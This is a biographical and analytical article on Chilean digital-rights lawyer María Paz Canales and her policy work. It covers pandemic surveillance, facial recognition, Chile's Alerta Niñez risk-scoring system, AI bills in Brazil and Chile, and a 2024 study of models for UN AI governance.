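# María Paz Canales: digital-rights lawyer, from Derechos Digitales to Global Partners Digital

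## Legal training and the leadership of Derechos Digitales, to 2021

María Paz Canales is a Chilean lawyer who works on human rights and digital technology. She is Head of Policy and Advocacy at Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works internationally to bring human rights into the rules for digital technology. GPD's staff page *Maria Paz Canales* lists her fields there as data protection, artificial intelligence (AI), freedom of expression, competition and intellectual property. From 2017 to 2021 she directed Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that began in Chile in 2005 and works across Latin America on human rights in the digital environment. As director she dealt largely with phone records, street cameras and pandemic apps, and she later applied the same legal tests to AI.

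### Education and early practice

Canales earned a law degree at the University of Chile, according to CircleID's biography *Maria Paz Canales*, and a master's degree specialising in law and technology at the University of California, Berkeley. The World Health Organization, on whose expert group she later sat, says in its own biography, *Maria Paz Canales*, that she also worked in private practice and academia on telecommunications regulation, competition, data protection and intellectual property. Her published biographies give no dates, law firms or universities for that work, so the only documented event before 2016 is the founding of Derechos Digitales.

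### The founding of Derechos Digitales

Derechos Digitales grew out of the free culture movement, which resisted the expansion of copyright and wanted people to be free to copy and share creative and scientific work. In an anniversary essay, the organisation traces its beginnings to free software and to the Creative Commons licences, standard terms under which authors let others reuse their work. It adapted those licences for Chile. The oldest text on its website, from 5 May 2005, explains and endorses free software. That month Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela, the founder and then director, wrote that the internet could give ordinary citizens the chances to speak that large economic groups already had. For years the organisation's allies were mainly engineers and lawyers.

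Accounts of who founded Derechos Digitales differ in wording. GPD calls Canales a co-founder, while the WHO and CircleID biographies describe her as part of the founding group or team. The Universidad de Chile's page *Academics* lists Álvarez Valenzuela as a founder, and OpenGlobalRights' profile *Claudio Ruiz* credits Ruiz, a later executive director, with founding it. These accounts are compatible if Canales was one of several founders. None describes what she did in 2005.

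Derechos Digitales' *Reporte Anual 2016* (2017) lists Canales as president of the board. In 2016, the organisation and three other groups lost a case in Chile's Supreme Court to ground surveillance balloons that carried cameras over two districts of Santiago. The court accepted that the cameras could violate privacy and the inviolability of the home, but it let the balloons fly on condition that the operators took protective measures.

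### How human rights law tests a restriction

Privacy, like most rights, is not absolute. A state may restrict it if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary for a legitimate aim (no gentler measure would do), and is proportionate, meaning that the damage to the right does not outweigh the gain. In an April 2020 article that Bot Populi republished in English, Canales added adequacy, which requires that the measure be capable of achieving its aim. She insisted on legislation because it is the democratic instrument for balancing rights against one another in the open, and wrote that even a lawful restriction must leave the essence of the right intact. For the balloons, applying the test would mean asking which law lets a municipality film from the air, whether fixed cameras or patrols would work as well, and whether safer streets justify cameras that can film inside people's homes.

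The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply this reasoning to companies. States must protect people from abuse by businesses, businesses must respect human rights, and people who are harmed must have access to a remedy. The Principles are an agreed standard, not a treaty. Canales (2020), in *A tech-optimistic heresy flourish during the pandemic*, summarises them more loosely and assigns all three duties to companies. But she specifically demands that a phone company giving a government aggregated location data should tell its users beforehand what it will hand over, who will get it and how it will protect individuals.

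Impact assessment is the procedure for finding such problems early. *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, a 2021 report by Jamila Venturini and Vladimir Garay that Canales reviewed, distinguishes two kinds. A privacy impact study covers the risks of using personal data. A human rights impact assessment is a broader process for identifying, understanding, assessing and dealing with the harm that an activity or policy may do to any of the rights of the people it affects.

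### Executive director from 2017

Claudio Ruiz signed Derechos Digitales' annual report for 2015 as executive director, and Canales took over in 2017. In 2016 the organisation had a core team of thirteen and a budget of about 536,000 US dollars. In her first message as director, Canales wrote that governments and companies should weigh more than public security and economic development when they decide about technology. A year later, in the report for 2017, she criticised a "technosolutionist" state that applies technology like a spell against a society's historical problems. She warned that systems that do not account for the needs of rural communities, indigenous peoples or people with disabilities would reinforce old discrimination.

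Two campaigns from that year show how the organisation worked under her, though the record does not separate her share from the institution's. One opposed a Chilean decree, known to critics as the "spy decree", that would have laid the ground for mass collection of metadata, the records of who contacts whom, when and from where. Derechos Digitales was the first organisation to submit formal legal arguments against it to the Contraloría General, the office that reviews the legality of government acts.

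The other was a report, *Quién Defiende Tus Datos* ("Who Defends Your Data"), published in March 2017, which compared the privacy policies of Chilean internet providers. Canales's message explains that companies have a reason to compete on privacy if customers can compare them on it. Derechos Digitales' own *20 years defending digital rights* credits the report with pushing companies towards more transparency and notes that allied groups repeated the exercise elsewhere in the region.

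Canales's later employer, Global Partners Digital (GPD), was already working with Derechos Digitales in 2017. "Global Partners" supplied 14.65 per cent of Derechos Digitales' budget that year, second only to the Ford Foundation, and GPD ran two of the year's projects, one on surveillance in the global south and one on public participation in Chile's cybersecurity policy.

### The Internet Governance Forum

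Canales also took on roles in international internet policy. In 2005, at the Tunis phase of the World Summit on the Information Society, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum for dialogue on internet policy. The resulting Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. It makes no binding rules and is multistakeholder, meaning that civil society, companies and technical experts take part alongside governments.

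The Internet Governance Forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group advises on preparing the forum's annual meeting. Members sit in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership Renewed to Guide Preparations for Internet Governance Forum*, though the UN expects them to have wide contacts in their own sector. Under the forum's selection terms, governments may hold up to 40 per cent of the seats, and the other three sectors divide the rest equally. Members are appointed for one year and can serve at most three terms in a row.

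The Internet Governance Forum's official list for 2019 records Canales as a first-term civil society member representing the Civil Society Coordination Group. WHO dates her membership to 2019–2021, which would be the full three terms. She also sat on the programme committee of the Latin American and Caribbean forum from 2017 to 2022, at first on behalf of Derechos Digitales, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Canales, Maria Paz*. These bodies set meeting agendas and have no say over what states do afterwards, but serving on them gave her several years inside a UN process that reserves seats for civil society.

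### Technology against Covid-19

Her long essay on pandemic technology, published in Spanish in June 2020 and in English that September, is the fullest record of her thinking in this period. Chile had 174,293 recorded infections and 3,323 deaths when she wrote it. The "heresy" of the title is believing, without evidence, that technology will work against a pandemic. Canales calls this a heresy against science because science requires evidence first. She sorted the proposed uses of technology into six groups, from least to most intrusive.

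| Use | What the technology does | Main reservation in Canales's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Health information | Websites, apps and chatbots pass on medical advice | It amplifies whatever trust the sender already has, and cannot create it |
| Symptom self-check | A questionnaire produces a recommendation | False alarms fill clinics, false reassurance spreads the virus |
| Data for health policy | Agencies combine public records and phone data | People without a phone or a connection drop out of the picture |
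| Contact tracing | Phones log other phones nearby and warn their owners | Patchy accuracy and too few users |
| Mobility and work passports | A code or certificate decides who may travel or work | Uncertain immunity, and a reason for the poor to seek infection |
| Confinement enforcement | Bracelets, selfies or phone signals check on quarantine | Surveillance of people who have committed no crime |

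Canales discusses contact tracing at the greatest length. In the Bluetooth systems she describes, each phone sends out random, short-lived identifiers and stores those it picks up from nearby phones. When someone tests positive in a decentralised system, that person's identifiers go out to the other phones, and each phone checks for a match and calculates its owner's risk. In a centralised system such as Singapore's, the patient gives the health authority the identifiers their phone has stored, and the authority alerts the people they belong to. Canales reports a broader technical consensus behind decentralised designs because they collect less data and leave officials little to misuse. However, an attacker can inject false identifiers into a decentralised system and make a whole group of people appear exposed.

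She doubts that the apps would work, because Bluetooth detects a neighbour's phone through a wall and because the studies she cites put the necessary uptake at 40 to 60 per cent of the population, in a region where many people have no smartphone or reliable connection. She concedes that lower uptake helps when apps supplement human tracers. She looks favourably on New Zealand, whose app kept a diary of visited places on the user's own phone for tracers to consult, and whose government published a privacy impact assessment with it. In June 2020 few of the apps had a track record, so her case on effectiveness rested on technical limits rather than measured results. A health minister could have answered that people would also die while governments waited for proof. Canales's reply is to give technology a modest role alongside human work and attach conditions to its use.

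Brazil's Supreme Court applied the legal test to a government order requiring phone operators to share customers' personal information with the national statistics agency. The court suspended the order because it did not make clear what the data were for and lacked safeguards for handling them.

The conditions changed between her two texts. In April she had listed six things that emergency legislation must contain:

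- a strict definition of the emergency;
- a named body with access to the data;
- a description of which data it may use and how;
- an end date for the access, with deletion where appropriate;
- security measures;
- outside control over misuse.

By June there were eight. The additions were a guarantee that the data represent marginalised groups and an evaluation of each tool's effectiveness and its effect on human rights beyond privacy. The April article had concentrated on the risk of the state knowing too much about people, and distinguished surveillance of the virus's spread from surveillance of its carriers. The longer essay gives equal weight to people the data leave out.

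Her background in competition law shows in a passage on apps that bundled health advice, self-diagnosis and location tracking. She argued that bundling makes consent hard to give or refuse because a person cannot accept one function and decline another, and she wanted limits on it like those in competition and consumer law. She was harsher on surveillance companies, such as the Israeli spyware firm NSO, that offered their products for contact tracing. She interpreted the Guiding Principles as requiring a human rights impact assessment before any such deployment.

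Health law scholars were using the same framework. In *Analyzing the Human Rights Impact of Increased Digital Public Health Surveillance*, Sekalala, Dagron and colleagues (2020) also examined how far tracking apps legitimately restricted rights, and argued that human rights protect the public from regulatory overreach.

### Facial recognition in Latin America

Canales had a smaller part in the facial recognition report, as one of three reviewers. Venturini and Garay, both of Derechos Digitales, wrote it for Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American digital-rights groups. Member organisations gathered the data in April and May 2021 through information requests, interviews, searches and local contacts.

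The researchers documented 38 government systems in nine countries, ten of them in Chile. Twenty-two were running, and only seven dated from before 2018. Thirty served public security. The researchers found no specific legal basis for 24 of the systems. For most of the other 14, officials relied on rules written for other purposes, such as ordinary video surveillance. Most of the systems therefore failed the test's first requirement, a legal basis, which comes before necessity and proportionality.

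Hardly any of the systems had gone through an impact study. The body of the report describes one partial exception, a system for finding fugitives in Buenos Aires whose operators said they had run tests to reduce errors. The conclusion, however, counts two systems with prior studies. On either count, at least 36 systems went ahead without a study. The Buenos Aires system had produced at least two false matches, one of which put an innocent person in detention for six days.

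Venturini and Garay say their list is incomplete because it covers only what civil society groups could find. Chilean agencies were slow to answer requests, which left most suppliers there unidentified. The percentages therefore describe these 38 cases, not every system in the region. Venturini and Garay note the bans and moratoria that other governments had begun to impose. They themselves call for transparency, democratic debate and public participation in decisions about the technology.

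Canales left the directorship on 1 September 2021. Derechos Digitales' *The Start of a New Cycle* announced that Venturini and J. Carlos Lara would succeed her as co-directors and that she would stay on to work on international policy. Her title became Global Policy Advisor, according to Bot Populi's author page *María Paz Canales*. In 2020, she had published a chapter on automated decisions.

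## From criticism of automated decisions to advice on AI laws, 2019–2023

Canales published her chapter on automated decisions in March 2020, a month before her first article on pandemic technology. Five Latin American governments were then drafting or starting to carry out national AI strategies, believing the technology would solve social problems faster or better. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI*, Canales (2020) asked what a government should have to establish before it lets software help decide who gets a benefit, how a court case ends or whether an accused person goes free.

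### The argument of the 2020 chapter

Canales begins by noting that experts disagree about what AI is, and that most of what governments in the region announced as AI was simpler software that processes large amounts of data and automates a decision or assists the person making it. She treats all of these as one category, "automated decision making systems or AI", because the social consequences do not depend on how sophisticated the software is. For example, a crude formula can wrongly deny someone a benefit, as a neural network can.

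The first question about any such system is what it is for. Canales sorts the usual answers into two groups: using public money more efficiently and securing people's rights. The two are compatible, but officials do not always consider them together, and a system that meets its efficiency target may damage a right its objectives leave out. She wants authorities to debate the aim in public so that people can compare the system with other ways of reaching it and perhaps find one that would do less harm. This resembles the legal test of necessity, except that she expects citizens to take part in the comparison.

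Canales then argues that government records in Latin America reflect societies that discriminate by gender, race and income, so using them to automate decisions means "conditioning the future to our past of discrimination and inequality". She still sees a use for data, and points to the A+ Alliance, an initiative that examines data from a gender perspective so that algorithms can help correct the inequality women have faced. But she wants governments to work out which data would serve social justice before they build anything.

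Many experts proposed managing the remaining risks through ethics. Canales accepted ethics as a starting point but objected that states already have binding duties under their constitutions and international human rights law. More than 80 sets of AI principles existed by then, and she doubted that another was worth the effort. She argued that three automated systems exert control over vulnerable people who are in no position to consent: Alerta Niñez, a Chilean system for flagging children at risk; Prometea, which Argentina used in judicial cases; and Prisma, a Colombian tool for predicting reoffending. An ethical code gives these people no way to appeal or claim reparation.

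With the last step, she answered the governments, journalists and engineers who had often asked her whether data protection law was enough. She pointed out that Bolivia and Ecuador had no such law, Brazil and Paraguay had no independent authority to enforce theirs, and Chile's authority could not supervise private companies. She also argued that even a good law would not be enough, because data protection mostly gives individuals rights over their own information, while an automated system can put a whole group at a disadvantage.

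As a practical step, she proposes that public bodies, companies and the international agencies that finance many of the region's systems carry out impact assessments. She concedes that human rights law cannot resolve questions of social justice by itself. She does not specify in the chapter which findings should stop a project, but she began to do so when she advised legislators.

### Who took part in the national strategies

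Canales applied her demand for public debate to the strategies themselves, and only Uruguay came out well.

| Country | How the government prepared its strategy | Canales's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | A four-stage public consultation between April and June 2019 | Very open, with companies of different sizes, academics, engineers and civil society |
| Argentina | Working groups by topic, on a calendar running to June 2019 | Companies and academics predominated at the related conferences |
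| Chile | A committee of ten experts, convened in August 2019 | Highly qualified, but not representative, and unclear about how others could contribute |
| Colombia | Consultation on a digital transformation policy, approved in November 2019 | AI came in late, so most comments concerned other matters |
| Mexico | A one-month survey in 2018 with 1,585 participants | Too short and too narrow to count as an inclusive debate |

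The most telling figures come from Mexico, where 92 per cent of respondents came from government, business and academia, 3 per cent came from the social sector, and 62 per cent were men. Canales argues that wider participation also improves the quality of a policy, especially on a subject that touches so many fields. Her comparison supports the criticism of who took part, but it cannot show that Uruguay ended up with a better strategy, since most of the others were unfinished when she wrote.

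### Alerta Niñez

The chapter mentions Alerta Niñez ("Child Alert") only in a footnote. A year later, in *The Child Alert System*, Valderrama (2021) investigated the system for Derechos Digitales in enough detail that each of Canales's questions can be asked about it.

The system grew out of a three-month contract that began in November 2018. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, the centre's researchers and Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University studied whether a predictive tool was feasible and built a first model for the Ministry of Social Development. The ministry started the pilot in 2019 in new municipal children's offices. The software combined government records about a family with data on its neighbourhood, such as burglaries and unemployment, and gave each child a risk score. Each office received a list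 ranked by score, and case managers tried up to three times within ten working days to reach a family and invite it into the programme. Families could refuse. Those that accepted received a home visit, an assessment and a support plan lasting up to four months.

The ministry wanted to use the tool to prevent violations of children's rights, but the prototype predicted only whether a child would die or be separated from the family within two years. Much abuse leads to neither outcome. Separation also depends on what the authorities decide, so a model trained on it partly reflects which children the state has removed from home before. Valderrama could not establish which outcome the ministry's final version predicted.

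The data had the flaw Canales describes. Poor families have more contact with public services and leave more records. The developers found that their models were better at identifying the poorer children among those later separated from their families, and so more likely to miss a child in danger in a rich household. Valderrama adds that neighbourhood variables could direct too many visits to poor districts, where each visit might produce further alerts. In 2021 the alerts that local staff entered did not yet feed the model, so this feedback loop was only a risk for later versions. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Risk Scoring Children in Chile* (2022) predicted that the tool would flag indigenous children disproportionately, because indigenous groups have the country's highest poverty rates. The developers had written that they saw no concerns about race in Chile like those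 in the United States.

The case on consent is less clear-cut than her chapter suggests. Families took part voluntarily, but the consent form referred to data needed for "the targeting of services" without mentioning a risk score, and the software had already ranked the child by the time a family saw the form. Valderrama found no procedure for repairing the harm of a false alarm. Data protection law would help a mother correct an error in her file, but would do little for one whose child scored high because of the burglary rate in her street.

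The pilot reached 3,354 children in twelve municipalities by August 2020. As of November, the predictive tool had identified 56.8 per cent of the children then receiving help, and the rest had been identified through alerts from other programmes and local staff. The tool's score was therefore the largest single source of cases, although in the procedure it was, as officials said, one input among several. The ministry refused to release the model's performance indicators, so outsiders could not tell how many of the flagged children had been in danger or whether the visits protected them. Officials said that a Spanish firm, Eticas Consulting, would audit the system for bias, but no results were public when Valderrama finished.

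Performance data matter because similar tools have failed elsewhere. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice describes one that Illinois scrapped after it rated hundreds of children as certain to suffer injury and missed some who died.

The Chilean ministry planned to expand Alerta Niñez between 2020 and 2022. The children's offices survived; the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Informe Primer Trimestre 2025* (2026) covers agreements running into 2025. In March 2026 the official gazette, Diario Oficial (2026), cited a regulation on a targeting instrument for the early detection of rights violations. That description fits Alerta Niñez but does not confirm that the same model is in use. In September 2025 Chile's Transparency Council reviewed automated systems that affect access to benefits and services and found gaps in what agencies disclose, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's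 *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

Contreras and Orchard (2026) report in *Evidencia que protege* that heavy workloads, the emotional weight of cases and personal bias make unaided judgements vary from one assessor to the next. A defender of prediction could cite this in favour of algorithms, but Contreras and Orchard reject algorithms trained on administrative data as the best option for Chile, partly because these may overestimate risk among indigenous and other excluded groups. They prefer a structured guide, in which research determines the factors and a professional makes the final judgement. The guide they are developing covers children already in the protection service, whom Alerta Niñez left out, so it is not a direct replacement for that system. It is still the kind of alternative that Canales wants governments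 to compare before they buy software.

### The WHO expert group on health

While writing about welfare and courts, Canales sat on an expert group on AI in health care that WHO appointed in September 2019. According to WHO's *Big data and artificial intelligence*, the group's mandate was to identify ethical challenges, develop principles and advise governments, companies and health providers. The group also guided a WHO publication on phone-based contact tracing, the subject of Canales's long essay that year.

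Its main guidance appeared in June 2021 after eighteen months of deliberation. It recommends that those who design, regulate and use AI for health follow six principles:

- protect human autonomy;
- promote well-being, safety and the public interest;
- ensure that people can understand how a system works;
- make someone responsible and accountable for it;
- ensure inclusiveness and equity;
- promote systems that are responsive and sustainable.

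WHO had asked the campaign group Privacy International to review the guidance. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, Privacy International praised the guidance for its grounding in human rights and its candour about bias. It criticised the guidance for not challenging the assumption that AI makes health care more efficient, for which it saw little evidence. It added that ethical guidance cannot replace legislation with effective enforcement. Canales belonged to the group that produced the guidance, but she had already made both points in her own chapter.

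WHO also credits the expert group with later publications, including guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of material, such as text and images. WHO credits the group as a whole, so the credit does not show what any one member contributed.

### Advice to Brazil's Senate

On 9 June 2022 Canales, by then global policy adviser at Derechos Digitales, spoke by video to a commission of jurists at Brazil's Senate. The commission was holding an international seminar as part of its work on a text to replace three AI bills (Senado Federal, *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Her panel also included the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

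The slides by Canales, in *Democracy and fundamental rights*, open with the question from her chapter, now extended to "AI for what and for whom?" They then turn the argument into a list of what a law should cover:

- human rights impact assessment;
- participatory design and continuing assessment;
- equity;
- transparency, including explainability;
- safety;
- liability;
- redress;
- independent oversight.

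She told the jurists that such a law would depend on other laws. She argued that data protection, open data, digital skills and trained public servants would do more for equity than ethical principles or general goals written into an AI statute. She added that a country should also consider who is missing from its data and who lacks a device or an internet connection.

She objected, among other things, to the phrase "guarantee of a progressive adoption of Artificial Intelligence" because she did not accept adoption as a goal in itself. She argued that governments should foster it only where evidence shows a benefit for human development. She also called the phrase "when necessary" problematic when applied to human oversight. She went further than in 2020 by asking for clear prohibitions alongside impact assessments. She quoted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had called for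 bans on applications that cannot comply with human rights law and for moratoriums on high-risk systems until safeguards exist. These measures address what should stop a project, and they anticipate her later work on AI red lines.

Her chapter had defined AI broadly, and Russell gave a technical reason for doing so. One system may use machine learning and another a table to make identical decisions, so a law that covers only the first gives companies a reason to switch methods.

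The commission's chair, the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, presented the argument that AI was still taking shape and that early state intervention might inhibit innovation. One of the three bills, which had already passed the lower house, avoided absolute bans because its supporters thought that later or sector-specific rules could better follow the technology as it matured. Canales had answered the concern about innovation in 2020 by arguing that regulation gives innovation a sustainable framework and that states can add economic incentives. She offered no evidence for this, and her Brazilian slides include no estimate of what an impact assessment would cost a small developer. Cueva reported a better argument for her side, that the lack of a law leaves companies uncertain about their liability and discourages investment.

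Canales's demand for evidence before adoption is hard to meet, because a government often learns whether a system works only by trying it. A limited trial with published results would satisfy both sides. Alerta Niñez was a trial, but the ministry cited its pilot status as a reason to withhold information.

The jurists' draft became Bill 2338, which the president of the Senate introduced in May 2023. The Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies for approval. This version prohibits some uses of AI and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. Several speakers at the seminar had asked for one or both of these measures, so the overlap with Canales's list does not show that she influenced the bill.

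### The move to GPD and the Chilean bill

Canales moved to Global Partners Digital (GPD) between that seminar and October 2023, when she presented slides on a Chilean AI bill as GPD's director of legal affairs, public policy and research. By early 2025 GPD listed her as co-Head of Policy and Advocacy, and she later became Head.

The slides by Canales, in *Regulación de inteligencia artificial con perspectiva de Derechos Humanos*, reuse much of the Brazilian presentation and add five principles from GPD. Regulation should:

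1. rest on international human rights law;
2. follow a risk-based approach from design to deployment;
3. promote open and inclusive design and use;
4. guarantee transparency;
5. hold designers and deployers responsible for risks and harm.

The first two principles can conflict. A risk-based law concentrates its duties on the most dangerous systems and regulates the rest lightly, but a person's rights apply whatever category a system falls into. How well such a law protects rights therefore depends heavily on how it draws its categories, which was the subject of most of Canales's criticism of the bill.

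The date of her slides and their description of the bill fit number 15.869-19, which a group of deputies introduced in April 2023, though the slides do not name it. She praised its ban on systems of unacceptable risk, its general transparency requirements and its attempt to balance innovation with fundamental rights. She proposed replacing its definition of AI with one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. That definition, like her own usage since 2020, is based on what a system does.

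She also found the list of high-risk systems too short, giving health as an example, and asked how regulators would measure risk. Article 10 of the bill required developers to provide information but did not mention a system's limitations or the origin of its data, both of which Valderrama had tried to learn about Alerta Niñez. She marked the level of the sanctions for revision but did not indicate on the slide whether they were too light or too heavy.

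The Chilean government introduced its own bill in May 2024, and Congress merged it with the deputies' bill. The Chamber of Deputies passed the combined bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

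## The 2024 study of institutions as models for UN governance of AI

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General created the High-level Advisory Body on AI to propose how the world should govern the technology. Its 38 members came from governments, companies, civil society and universities. Canales was not a member, but in April 2024 she and two co-authors offered the group a study of the institutions it was considering as models.

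### The interim report

The Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), that December. It proposed seven functions for an international system:

1. assess regularly where AI is heading and what its effects may be;
2. make national rules compatible with one another and with international norms;
3. develop common standards for safety and risk management;
4. help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit;
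5. share talent, computing power and data;
6. monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses;
7. hold states and companies to agreed norms.

The members wanted to settle the functions before choosing an organisation to carry them out, but they named existing institutions as inspiration. They pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reports on the state of climate science, for regular assessment. They mentioned CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for sharing resources, and also suggested the IAEA's practices for incident reporting. Their example of how to spread benefits was Gavi, an alliance that brings vaccines to poorer countries.

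Canales and her co-authors objected that the Advisory Body had not examined how well these institutions worked or how they affected human rights, although it had made human rights law one of its guiding principles.

### How the study judged institutions

In *AI Global Governance* (2024), Canales, Ellie McDonald and Ian Andrew Barber examined 17 institutions and procedures that the interim report or academic papers had suggested as models. They wrote the study for GPD and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, and grouped the 17 by the main job each could do for AI.

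| Primary function | What it involves | Institutions and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Research development | Producing and sharing scientific knowledge | CERN; European Molecular Biology Laboratory |
| Access | Making infrastructure, knowledge and skills available | Gavi |
| Risk monitoring | Collecting information about risks to human rights | IPCC; Financial Stability Board; UK AI Safety Institute |
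| Accountability | Checking whether states or companies keep their commitments | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force; OECD guidelines for multinational companies; two UN human rights committees; Universal Periodic Review; World Trade Organization dispute settlement |
| Coordination | Exchanging information among governments and other groups | UN forum on sustainable development; SWIFT, the bank messaging network; OECD AI Policy Observatory; a proposed UN advisory service on digital human rights |

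The advisory service did not exist yet, so the authors could discuss only what it might contribute.

For the others, they first identified the rights each institution helps or harms, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main covenants that put it into law, and the newer right to a healthy environment. They then looked at how the institution runs, including what it publishes, who can appeal against its decisions, who pays for it and how far a single government can steer it. They also asked about the influence of civil society and the Global Majority, GPD's term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean.

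The authors did not score the institutions. Mostly, they recommended which features the UN should keep and which it should change if it copied an institution. They could therefore recommend an institution for one job and reject it for another.

### Verdicts on four institutions

The IPCC works in assessment cycles of about five years and adopts its reports by consensus. Canales and colleagues repeat the criticism that the consensus rule lets states press for the removal of relevant evidence, including evidence about human rights, though they give no example of a finding that was removed. They recommend that an AI panel collect information from many groups and publish it without having to reach agreement. They say the panel should report where experts disagree, as the UK AI Safety Institute has committed to doing. They also want shorter cycles and funding for Global Majority scientists, because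 most IPCC experts come from the Global North.

Geden (2025), however, describes a core function of the IPCC as creating a "scientifically authoritative but politically legitimized consensus". On this view, the bargaining is useful because a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it in later negotiations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) contains a compromise in which an advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority, so a single objector could not block a passage.

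The US government doubted the model for another reason. In its feedback on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, it argued that the IPCC had succeeded because climate scientists already agreed on much. AI researchers did not, it said, so a panel's "consensus" would reflect its members' intuitions. A panel that reports disagreement, as the study recommends, largely avoids this problem. But the study is inconsistent on this point, because the first step in its final ranking still includes "building scientific consensus".

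The authors criticized the IAEA for both promoting peaceful nuclear energy and policing it. They thought an AI agency would struggle to restrict dangerous uses in some countries while urging the rest of the world to use more AI. They added that the IAEA responded slowly to the Fukushima disaster and can write safety standards for nuclear power but not enforce them. They therefore opposed it as a model for monitoring risk.

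In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body nevertheless praised the IAEA's monitoring of compliance with safeguards agreements. 182 states have signed these agreements, which the agency backs with inspections and the threat of Security Council action. The study's criticism of weak enforcement applies to power plant safety and largely not to these safeguards. But the Advisory Body saw a limit to the comparison, because it expected weaponised AI to be cheaper to build and easier to hide than nuclear weapons.

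The two groups agreed about the IAEA's approach to access. The agency gives technical help to states that accept its rules, and Canales and colleagues wanted access to AI to depend on standards in the same way.

Gavi appealed to the authors because civil society has a permanent seat on its board and because it can negotiate with powerful drug companies. A few multinational companies control advanced AI models, so a UN body that shares AI would need similar bargaining power. The authors also report criticism that Gavi has favoured new, expensive vaccines over wider access to cheaper ones, and that the people it serves have no direct voice in running it. The first criticism matters for AI too, since a fund could buy a company's newest model where an older or open one would do. As remedies, the authors proposed giving beneficiaries a say and investing in local institutions as well as technology.

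Canales and her colleagues advise against copying the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. They found that its rules lead banks to refuse customers or whole regions they consider risky, which hurts vulnerable people and civil society organisations, and that third parties cannot seek redress. This is their clearest disagreement with the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which called the task force a useful template because its reviews are flexible and ignoring its recommendations damages the reputations of governments and companies. Both assessments can be right, because the fear of a bad review that makes governments comply also makes banks overcautious. AI companies under similar pressure might withdraw from poorer countries.

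### The four-step order

The authors used these comparisons to rearrange the seven functions into four steps. The last column of the table shows how long the Advisory Body had expected it would take to set up comparable tasks.

| Step in the study | Functions it draws on | Timetable in the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence and risk monitoring | 1 and part of 6 | 6–12 months |
| 2. Shared legal and technical standards, based on human rights | 2 and 3 | 12–24 months |
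| 3. Access to knowledge, data and infrastructure | 4 and 5 | 12–24 months |
| 4. Accountability, including rapid response, enforcement and remedy | 7 and part of 6 | 36 months |

The study kept enforcement last, as the Advisory Body had, but it placed access to AI after standards. The interim report had scheduled the two together. The authors feared that distributing AI without risk monitoring or a human rights benchmark would undermine national authorities trying to enforce their own laws.

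The harm from any delay would fall on Global Majority countries. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models is in a developing country. The study does not estimate how long agreement on standards would take. Its favourable assessment of the IAEA suggests a quicker arrangement, in which each transfer of technology carries conditions and countries need not wait for a complete set of global standards.

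### Why enforcement comes last

Canales and colleagues thought accountability needed more agreement first, though they did not consider it less urgent than the other functions. In their account, effective enforcement requires agreed norms, a review process open to groups outside government, penalties for breaking the norms, and redress for those harmed.

They had evidence that weaker arrangements fail. In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine one another's human rights records, but a state can ignore the recommendations it receives. The World Trade Organization's dispute system had stalled because the seats on its appeals body were empty. They also wanted the UN to avoid duplicating other schemes, such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the national offices that hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for companies. Those offices had handled more than 500 cases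 since 2000. They thought the UN was better at bringing governments together than at enforcing rules, and that much of the enforcement had to come through national laws on data protection, discrimination, consumers and competition. Canales had made a similar point to the Brazilian jurists in 2022.

The campaign group Access Now argues for moving faster. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, it recalls the "toothless" ethics guidelines of 2018 and calls for enforceable rules. It wants the UN to define which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and take steps to prohibit them. The Advisory Body also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late.

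In its *Intervention AI Dialogue* (2026), Derechos Digitales pointed out that affected communities usually don't have time to wait for scientific consensus. It asked for support so that civil society groups can document harm independently.

But Access Now also complains that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty are full of exemptions. This supports the study's view that enforcement achieves little before governments agree on what to enforce, but it weakens the study's case for leaving some of the work to that treaty. Waiting might not produce stronger rules either, because the governments and companies that won those exemptions would also take part in later negotiations.

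The study's best answer is that bans do not have to wait for the fourth step. It proposed that the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy then under negotiation, specify which uses of AI cannot comply with human rights law. Governments can agree on a ban, and national authorities can begin to enforce it, before any international agency exists to police it. National enforcement works only where those authorities are strong enough, and Canales had shown in her 2020 chapter that several Latin American countries lacked even a data protection regulator. The study's order of steps is therefore a convincing reason to postpone a world enforcement agency, but less convincing for people who cannot get a remedy at home.

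### The case against a large UN role

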